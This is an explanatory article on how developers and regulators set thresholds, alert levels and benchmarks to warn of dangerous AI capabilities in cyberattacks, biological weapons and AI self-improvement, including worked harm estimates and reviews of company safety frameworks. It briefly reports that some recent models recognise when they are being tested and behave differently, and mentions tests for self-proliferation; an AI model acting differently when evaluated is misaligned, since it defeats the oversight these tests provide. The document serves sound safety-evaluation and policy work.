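# Benchmarks and trend metrics that warn of safety-relevant AI capabilities

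## What does it take to see a dangerous capability coming?

Dangerous-capability evaluation means testing AI models for abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. Developers watch most closely for models that could break into defended computer networks, help people make biological or chemical weapons, or carry out AI research with little human involvement. They test their own models, usually before release, and governments also test them through bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

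A test that finds a dangerous capability in a finished model is useful, but it comes late. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop AI models, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that safeguards may take a good deal of money and lead time to prepare. Nobody can recall a model's files once someone has stolen or published them. Companies and governments therefore want advance warning. For that, they need a limit written down beforehand, tests that show how far models are from it, and an estimate of how fast they are approaching it.

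### From a threat model to an action

Anticipating a dangerous capability begins with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the capability could lead to a given harm. For biological weapons, developers write this account with specialists, who look for the step that stops most people today. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) gives an example in which experts believe that novices fail because they lack laboratory skill. A model that could coach a novice through laboratory procedures would remove that obstacle.

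A capability threshold follows from the threat model. It is a stated level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards or for a halt. For the parents, it is the ability to climb the gate. Google uses the same reasoning in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The company traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then defines the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to cause it.

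Nobody can measure a dangerous capability directly. Parents will not let a child try the gate at the top of the stairs, and no laboratory will give a novice a dangerous virus to see how far a chatbot's help gets them. Both rely instead on an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for the capability, such as the height of the furniture the child climbs or a model's score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI models. The score is usually the share of tasks done correctly, such as 43 out of 50.

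Testers then pick an alert level, a value of the indicator below the capability threshold, so that they have time to act once the indicator crosses it. If the gate is 75 centimetres high, the parents might set the alert level at the height of the sofa seat, 45 centimetres. Google sets its alert levels only slightly below its capability thresholds, in case a model reaches a threshold before the next full assessment. It calls this gap a safety buffer, and may test more often or move the alert level if progress speeds up.

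How much time the buffer gives depends on the trend. A child who climbed a 20-centimetre footstool in March and the sofa in May has gained 25 centimetres in two months and, at that pace, will manage the gate before August. Testers extrapolate from the scores of successive models in the same way. When a model reaches the alert level, the people responsible take an action they chose in advance. The parents order a higher gate, and a developer tightens security around the model, restricts who may use it, or stops work until safeguards exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such promises as "if-then commitments".

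For weapons, the indicator closest to the harm is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the other tools they have. If 12 of 20 people assemble a wardrobe correctly with a friend on the telephone, and 8 of 20 do so with only the printed leaflet, the friend's uplift is 4 in 20. Uplift is measured against a comparison group because a model that repeats a textbook adds little for someone who owns the textbook. The Frontier Model Forum regards trials that simulate large parts of an attack, often by comparing novices with and without a model, as the most direct widely available measure of risk. These trials are so expensive that developers may not be able to run one for every model.

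All these results depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get a model's best performance. Testers do not always know which methods are available. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) recall in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps raised its performance significantly. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which differences in elicitation shifted the results on certain tasks much more than differences between model versions did. A low score may thus reflect a weak test. The UK AI Security Institute has evaluators choose between testing best-case performance and testing expected everyday use. The best case is the relevant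 one for an early warning, since an attacker may try harder than an ordinary customer.

### Where the chain can break

One poor step can undermine the whole sequence. If the threat model is incomplete, testers look in the wrong place. Suppose experts agree that thinking up a new pathogen is the hard part of an attack, and a model fails at it. The model might still help with another part that nobody tested, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Shevlane and colleagues expect this problem to grow with very capable models, which could find routes to harm that no expert had thought of.

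If a threshold is vague, people can agree on every score and still disagree about whether a model has crossed it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) object in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders cannot check their conclusions.

Indicators fail when the score doesn't reflect the model's ability. A developer may train a model on the test's own questions, by accident or to pass an audit, which raises the score without improving the ability. Scores can also be too low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that some recent models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. It also recommends that testers publish their elicitation procedure and success criteria along with the result.

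An alert level should be low enough to leave time to respond before a model reaches the threshold, but high enough that models that pose no danger don't trigger it. Google allows itself to raise an alert level after a model crosses it if the company judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the threshold. This is reasonable if the original level was too cautious, but it also lets Google decide whether to disregard an alert that would delay its own release.

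A warning helps only if the developer has a response ready. Under the first version of Google DeepMind's policy, if a model reached the evaluation thresholds before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further deployment or development or take the much weaker step of adopting additional measures, such as more precise tests.

### Why a leaderboard gives no warning

Public leaderboards rank models by their scores on general benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and science. A rank shows how a model compares with its rivals, but a warning requires knowing how far the model is from a fixed level of ability. The top model may be far below that level, or several models may already have passed it. An average over many subjects also hides a sharp gain in one narrow field, such as finding flaws in software. Even an accurate score doesn't measure most of the other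 obstacles to causing a disaster, such as obtaining restricted materials and specialised facilities.

Benchmarks labeled as safety tests do not necessarily do better. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of such benchmarks, identifies cases in which their makers treated observed frequencies as probabilities and rated the severity of harm without a principled basis.

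General benchmarks are useful as a coarse filter. Developers can run them within days and, according to the Frontier Model Forum, use the results to decide which models need close study. They typically skip the full assessment for a model well below the frontier on general reasoning, and look more closely when scores jump unusually far from one generation to the next. The Forum adds that nobody can yet reliably predict how a particular gain in score will translate into real-world abilities.

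### When every model scores zero

A test of the dangerous skill itself can also be useless as a warning if every model scores zero until one passes. To see how this can happen, suppose a cyberattack has ten steps that must all succeed and, for simplicity, that a model has the same chance *p* of completing each step once it has completed the previous ones. Its chance of completing the whole attack is then *p*¹⁰.

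| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten | Expected completions in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 0.6 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 7.0 |

A tester who gives each model 20 attempts and counts only completed attacks will almost certainly record zero for the model that succeeds at 50% of steps, and more likely than not zero for the model at 70%. At 90%, the tester counts about seven successes and reports a sudden leap, although the underlying skill rose steadily. If the tester had given each step as a separate task, the scores would have been 50%, 70% and 90%, which would have given plenty of warning. Anterola and colleagues also multiply step probabilities in their model of cyberattacks, but with a different probability for each step.

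Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommended that dangerous-capability tests cover a wide range of difficulty, so that researchers can track progress as it nears a dangerous level. In Google's tests of its first Gemini models, reported in *Gemini* (2023), the more capable versions solved various entry-level hacking puzzles, but all the models struggled with puzzles that required longer exploration and planning. A test with just one hard puzzle would have shown only a failure. Some developers are now also experimenting with partial credit for incomplete solutions.

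Scores on individual steps are imperfect evidence of whether a model can do a whole task. A model may manage every step when a tester lays it out and still fail to put the steps together. Some abilities also emerge only in larger models, so developers can't detect them by testing smaller models beforehand.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. For safety, losing this ranking matters less than losing evidence that a model is not yet dangerous. A low score on a skill needed for a dangerous capability provided that evidence, but once every new model passes, testers have to find it elsewhere.

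### Capability, speed and harm

Discussions of AI risk often conflate how capable a model is, how fast models are improving, and how much harm would follow. A benchmark score measures only capability. Measuring the speed of improvement requires comparing models over time. The best-known measure of speed tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. When models reach a dangerous threshold also depends on where they start, so a slow trend that starts just below the threshold may cross it before a fast one that starts years away.

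Harm depends on the world as well as on the model. For each route to harm, Anterola and colleagues write the expected annual harm as

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm from a success. The harm to attribute to AI is the difference between this product with AI and without it. Take invented numbers: 1,000 attempts a year, of which 2% succeed and do $1 million of damage each, make $20 million. If a model raises the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $30 million, so the model has added $10 million. If the same model also draws in as many new attackers as there were before, the total is $60 million and the addition $40 million. Its capability is identical in both cases.

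Much of that difference depends on access to the model. The same paper multiplies the harm by a factor that equals 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's own service. The factor falls below 1 when the developer restricts access, and it can exceed 1 when the developer publishes the model's files, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. The paper presents its figures for cyberattacks as illustrative assumptions and gives none for biological weapons, citing too little evidence.

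OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do, while Google defines its own by additional expected harm, so one model can cross OpenAI's lower threshold without crossing Google's. For AI systems that automate AI research, Anterola and colleagues ask whether a model breaks the previous trend of AI progress, and they don't factor in harm.

### How the practice began

Before 2023, most ethics and safety evaluations covered issues such as bias, truthfulness and toxic language. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues, including researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed extending them to extreme risks, by which they meant damage on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, a model's ability to spread copies of itself. ARC Evals, the evaluations team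 of the Alignment Research Center, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for signs of self-proliferation before their wider release.

Company policies followed within months. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a framework from METR both date from 2023. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes them as attempts to set criteria for when an AI system poses unacceptable risk. In December 2023, Google described the dangerous-capability tests in its first Gemini report as an early warning system. By the time Google DeepMind published its policy in May 2024, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft had announced comparable methods, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. That month, at a summit in Seoul, AI companies pledged to set out the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate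 safeguards.

The policies were meant for models that did not yet exist. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) called the risks it addressed "beyond the reach of present-day models". Fourteen months later, Google reported in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that its newest model had reached none of the critical levels. But the model had improved so much at assisting cyberattacks that the company was testing more often and speeding up its safeguards. During 2025, several other developers announced that a model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that one had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

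## How are thresholds chosen before any model reaches them?

A company can set a threshold for models that don't exist yet by specifying the computing power that goes into a model, the model's abilities, the probability of harm, or the harm itself. Computing power is the easiest of these to check early, but it is the weakest guide to danger.

### Four kinds of threshold

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer chooses both quantities, so it can estimate the total before training starts.

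The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. The model in this example would cross it after training on another two trillion tokens, which would hardly make a harmless model dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it only as a first filter for deciding which models need closer study. A fixed threshold also becomes less meaningful as training methods improve. If developers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years with 5 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

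In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits on a quantity that lies somewhere between compute and ability. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. The developer then tests it on texts that were not in the training data and averages a penalty over all *n* tokens:

L = −(1/n) × Σ log p

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The result, called log-perplexity, falls as predictions improve. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

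OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a value that none of them will pass until they can monitor models better. He expects new transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which ones, and he concedes that the abilities that came with earlier values weren't clear beforehand either. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a general precaution rather than a response to a particular threat.

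Log-perplexity also doesn't reflect what developers do after pretraining. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values despite being almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. Values from different companies are also hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens differently and tests on its own data.

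A capability threshold describes what a model can do, such as breaking into a defended network without human help. Koessler and colleagues consider capabilities a better proxy for risk than compute, and easier to evaluate than risk itself. But testing requires a model, so a developer may not discover that it has crossed the threshold until it has paid for the training. The threshold also doesn't account for how many people would misuse the ability or how much damage they would do.

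A risk threshold limits the probability of a given level of harm. Koessler and colleagues take their examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have such a failure about once in 20 years. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. An AI company could likewise limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a cyberattack of a given size.

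A company could in principle forecast a model's abilities before training to check whether it would cross a risk threshold, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A company that has to keep its risk estimate below a threshold also has a reason to produce a low one.

An outcome threshold specifies a harm but not its probability. Anterola and colleagues class Google's cyber threshold of September 2025 as outcome-based. It concerns additional expected harm "at severe scale" from high-impact attacks. To check it, a developer works through scenarios before release and judges whether the model would make them more likely or more damaging. This keeps attention on the harm, but teams can disagree about what counts as severe, and a route to harm that nobody thought of won't trigger the threshold.

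Koessler and colleagues recommend combining these approaches. A company would decide how much risk it accepts, work out which abilities would push the risk above that level, and then rely mainly on those abilities when deciding whether to proceed. US nuclear regulators already use risk limits in a similar way, to determine which safety measures are adequate. Because the risk estimates are so poor, Koessler and colleagues want the risk figure to inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it.

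### From a harm to an ability

A threat model links an acceptable risk to a dangerous ability. Suppose a company wants to prevent criminals from shutting down a hospital's computers for ransom. Its analysts first list what the criminals must do: get into the network, extend their access from one machine to the servers that run the hospital, and disable those servers and the backups.

The analysts then estimate how often each step succeeds without AI. When there are several ways to complete a step, the attacker fails only if all of them fail. In an invented example, if tricking an employee works 30% of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 10% of the time, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37%. Anterola and colleagues use the same formula to combine alternative ways into a network. When every step must succeed, the probabilities multiply. If the attacker in the example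 then has a 5% chance of extending access and a 50% chance of disabling the servers, the whole attack succeeds in 0.37 × 0.05 × 0.5, or about 0.9%, of attempts.

Next, the analysts ask which step a model would have to improve to make a large difference.

| What the model changes | Chance that the whole attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9% |
| Getting in always succeeds | 2.5% |
| Disabling the servers always succeeds | 1.9% |
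| Extending access succeeds half the time | 9.3% |

Even a model that made the first step certain to succeed would not quite triple the overall success rate, while one that raised the middle step's chance of success to 50% would multiply it by ten. The middle step now stops most attackers, so the company would define its threshold as a model's ability to extend access through a defended network to critical servers without an expert's help.

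If the company would tolerate a success rate of at most 3%, it could also calculate how good the model can get at this step before exceeding that limit. Solving 0.37 × *p* × 0.5 = 0.03 gives a *p* of about 16%. A full calculation would include the number of attacks and the damage from each.

The result depends on the attacker. An intelligence agency may already manage the middle step most of the time, so the same AI model would help it little. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their model of cyberattacks doesn't adjust the probability of each step for the attacker's skill. OpenAI specifies the attacker in some of its thresholds, which refer to small organisations, novices or experts.

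### What the companies have written

OpenAI first decides which abilities need a threshold. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High threshold could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical threshold could open new ones.

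OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, uses numbered tiers. In cybersecurity, Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow High and Critical. The framework also lists harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as a severe risk, but OpenAI has no settled tiers for it. This risk is hard to measure before release, and OpenAI expects to rely on monitoring afterward.

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber follows the same reasoning as the hospital example. A model reaches it by removing existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. To reach Critical, a model would have to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only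 a broad goal.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also says AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording allows for that case, since it gives automation only as an example of removing a bottleneck, but both of its examples involve automation.

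Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 and had no cyber threshold as of July 2026. Its earlier text concerned the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", and Anthropic admitted at the time that the exact threshold was unclear.

| Threshold | Comparison it names | What testers could observe | Words left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
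| OpenAI, cyber, High | None | A complete attack on a defended practice network | "reasonably hardened" |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | None | Working attacks on unknown flaws, without human help | "many", "hardened" |
| Google, cyber, 2025 | Attackers without generative AI | Attackers' results with and without the model | "sufficient", "severe" |
| Anthropic, cyber, until February 2026 | None | New attack methods, complex malware | "significantly", "sophisticated" |
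| OpenAI, biology, Tier 2 | Tools available in 2021 | Novices' results with and without the model | "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, biology, Tier 3 | None | A complete production process without human help | "highly dangerous" |

The biology threshold in Tier 2 is unusual because it compares the model with the tools of a particular year. A model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what they could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Fixing the date means that gains from successive models are counted together. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with 2021 tools, and three successive models raise this to 14%, 18% and 22%. Each four-point increase may look acceptable when compared with the previous model, but the third model is twelve points above the 2021 figure. The drawback is that testers must keep the comparison group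 away from newer tools, including AI-assisted search.

OpenAI also uses a fixed baseline, 2024, in its thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. The sign of this could be either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second sign would come too late for a warning, and OpenAI labels it a lagging indicator. Anterola and colleagues argue that their test for AI research, a break in the trend of AI progress, covers the wording of all three companies' thresholds.

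Few tests can show that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI acknowledges that some tests can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't prove that a model has crossed. The company sets cutoff scores in advance, then considers expert opinion, attempts by specialists to misuse the model, and more expensive outside tests. When it can't rule out a crossing, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed, even without direct evidence. This is cautious, but the decision still depends on the company's overall judgement, which outsiders can't reproduce from the threshold's wording and the test scores.

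Both OpenAI and Google were still changing their policies in late 2026. According to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026), Google has added tracked tiers below its thresholds for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the critical and lower levels separately. Having both levels lets a company respond to a model that is dangerous enough to watch but not yet dangerous enough to restrict.

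OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It still used the existing levels on 5 November to rate a new model Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to employee use, and again before it reaches customers.

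### Why so few thresholds have numbers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, whether numerical or not. METR did find capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it examined in a separate review, which Anterola and colleagues cite. So companies usually describe the dangerous ability without defining the level of risk that makes it unacceptable.

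Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders have trouble examining an implicit limit. A written limit also makes it obvious when the company relaxes its standards. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry without any company appearing reckless.

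These scores rate companies' written policies, not their conduct. A company may be more careful than its policy requires, or may ignore the policy. The study also acknowledges that scoring involves subjective judgement and that low marks may be natural in so young a field. But a policy that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a good deal by copying one another.

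Requiring a number for every threshold would not solve the problem. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a numerical threshold for biological weapons but found too little evidence to defend one. A company that published a figure anyway would give a false impression of precision. Koessler and colleagues still favour writing down risk thresholds, partly because a company that sets its limit in advance will find it harder to justify accepting more risk later. They say regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set these limits, because doing so means weighing possible deaths against economic and social benefits.

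### What the law requires

Lawmakers have so far left most of the choice of thresholds to the companies. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has additional duties. The developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and giving the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria.

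The code asks companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It also asks them to estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their models has reached. Each company still chooses where its tiers begin.

California's SB 53 uses a higher compute threshold, 10²⁶ operations. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The law also sets an outcome threshold by defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures.

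In California, developers that violate their own frameworks face fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The risk of fines may discourage developers from setting precise thresholds. If a company promises to act when a model completes 30 of 50 named tasks, anyone with the results can see whether it broke its promise, which makes that promise much easier to enforce than one to act when a model provides "meaningful" assistance.

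In June 2026, Anthropic proposed US rules for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It wants the rules to eventually switch to capability-based criteria because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

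At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for a series of shared capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants the first threshold to test whether people can still monitor the model. At the same time, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory safety thresholds in legislation, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

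## How is a threshold turned into a test score with time to act?

To set an alarm, testers need to work out how dangerous a model with a given score would be, and then how far below the dangerous score to place the alarm.

### From a score to expected harm

Anterola and colleagues estimate the danger from cyberattacks in dollars a year. They apply the expected-harm formula described earlier to each type of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences:

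Added harm = Σ (N₁ × P₁ × h₁ − N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

The subscript 1 marks values with AI assistance, and 0 marks values without it.

Anterola and colleagues start with an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat this as the harm without AI and divide it among ten types of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. Anterola and colleagues assume 50,000 such attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion.

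Anterola and colleagues then ask what would happen if anyone could use Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, through an ordinary public service. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. They use this 60% as the success rate of new attacks on large companies, and assume the model would lead to 10% more ransomware attempts, or 5,000 more a year. At $4 million per successful attack, the added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

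| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Simple malware | 20 million | 15% | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15.0 billion |
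| Ransomware, smaller companies | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware, large companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12.0 billion |
| Data theft, large companies | 25,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $6.0 billion |
| Four most sophisticated types | about 3,300 | 2–5% | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion a year, but the test score affects only the $18 billion from the two rows for large companies. For GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that completed 2 of 10 attempts, the total would be $55.9 billion. A model that completed none would still add $49.9 billion, nearly all of it from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks that the test doesn't measure.

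The total is therefore a poor guide to where the alarm should go. Anterola and colleagues compare it with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53, although the law applies that figure to a single incident, not a year's total. A publicly available model's total would be about fifty times that figure even if the model scored zero, so no test score is low enough to keep the total under $1 billion. In the hospital example, by contrast, we could solve for the success rate at which the model became too dangerous.

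Most of the inputs are the authors' guesses. They chose the attempts, success rates and damage for each type of attack so that the ten products would add up to $500 billion, and they also chose the percentages of extra attempts. As they acknowledge, simple attacks account for a large share because of how they divided the sum. The 60% success rate comes from a real test, but on a simulated network rather than a real company's. When they instead multiply separate estimates for each stage of such an attack, they get an 8.4% chance of success, about a seventh of 60%, and they don't resolve the difference. At 8.4%, the two rows for large companies would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

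The calculation also applies the AI success rates only to the extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs adopted the model too, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm from ransomware against large companies would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI as well. If defenders' AI prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the four simplest types of attack, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

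Who can use the model matters far more than its score. By the paper's estimates, publishing the model's files would double the added harm from $67.9 billion to $135.8 billion, while limiting the model to vetted customers would cut it to about $0.3 billion. These adjustments are also guesses, but auditors can use them to check whether safeguards remove enough of the exposure. Bringing $67.9 billion below $1 billion would require removing about 98.5% of it.

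Anterola and colleagues propose an alarm rule that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole simulated attack with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, which no model had done before 2026. To avoid reacting to a lucky result, they require the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with their statistical method, a single success always meets this condition. For example, one success in ten attempts puts the lower end at about 0.3%.

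The chance of setting off the alarm therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack on each attempt has a 40% chance of setting off the alarm in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. The rule detects the ability only once a model has it, so a developer that needs months to prepare would also want an earlier alarm.

### Why biology has no figure

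Some of the evidence that Anterola and colleagues lack for biological weapons is historical. In cybersecurity, they can compare at least some of their inputs with records of past attacks. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the annual number is effectively zero, so nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of victims is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

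There is also no suitable indicator. An attacker needs knowledge, materials and practical laboratory skill, but existing tests mostly measure knowledge. Models already score near the maximum on some of these tests, yet more knowledge may barely raise an attacker's chance of success if the practical stages still stop most attackers. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, still distinguishes between the best models, and has the backing of several organisations.

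In one proposed alarm for biology, experts would estimate a model's uplift at each stage, along with their uncertainty. The alarm would go off if the combined estimates showed that the model could plausibly double the overall chance of success through gains at the practical stages. Those stage-by-stage estimates don't exist yet.

### Asking experts what a score means

Experts can also judge what a benchmark score means for a single step of an attack. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. Each puzzle's difficulty is rated by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. Models rarely solve a hard puzzle without also solving the easier ones, so the hardest puzzle a model can solve is a reasonable summary of its ability.

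The researchers selected five puzzles that had taken people between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve. They asked cybersecurity experts to imagine a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large company's systems. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of creating and installing working malware with a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder. The researchers told them the chance without a model was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts first made their own estimates, then discussed and revised them.

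They estimated that the models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. If the other steps stayed just as difficult, the stronger model would multiply the whole attack's success rate by 1.6 to 2.6. A company willing to accept at most a 40% chance at this step could look up the corresponding puzzle difficulty and treat it as the danger level.

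In this small pilot, only seven experts answered every question, and they disagreed widely. The researchers discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the task. Anterola and colleagues rejected the benchmark, Cybench, as an indicator because the best score had reached about 93% by July 2026. Once models can solve all the puzzles, the experts' estimates can't be used to tell a model that has just reached that level from one far beyond it.

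*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to every step of an attack. The experts give a most likely value and a range for each input. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a random value for each input, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to produce a range of possible harms with their probabilities. A company could then say, for example, that it is 90% confident that a model above a certain score would cause more than $1 billion of damage a year.

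The range matters because uncertainty grows when inputs are multiplied. If each of three independent inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, their product could be wrong by a factor of about seven. A cautious company would set its alarm at the score where there is, say, a 10% chance that the harm exceeds its limit, which is lower than the score where the most likely estimate exceeds that limit. Anterola and colleagues borrow the structure of this method but haven't run the simulation, so their $67.9 billion figure has no range.

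### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Where researchers have measured uplift directly, they may not need experts to interpret the scores. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past trials to predict the uplift of new models. They define uplift as a ratio, *U*: people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. In the wardrobe example, *U* is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5. The prediction is a regression, a weighted sum of scores on public benchmarks:

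U = β₀ + β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each *B* is a benchmark score, and researchers choose the weights β that make the equation best fit the results of earlier trials.

Suppose trials found uplifts of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 for models that scored 30%, 40% and 50% on a biology benchmark. Every ten points would then correspond to another 0.3 of uplift. A developer that wanted to run a new trial once the predicted uplift reached 2 would set the alarm at a score of about 57%.

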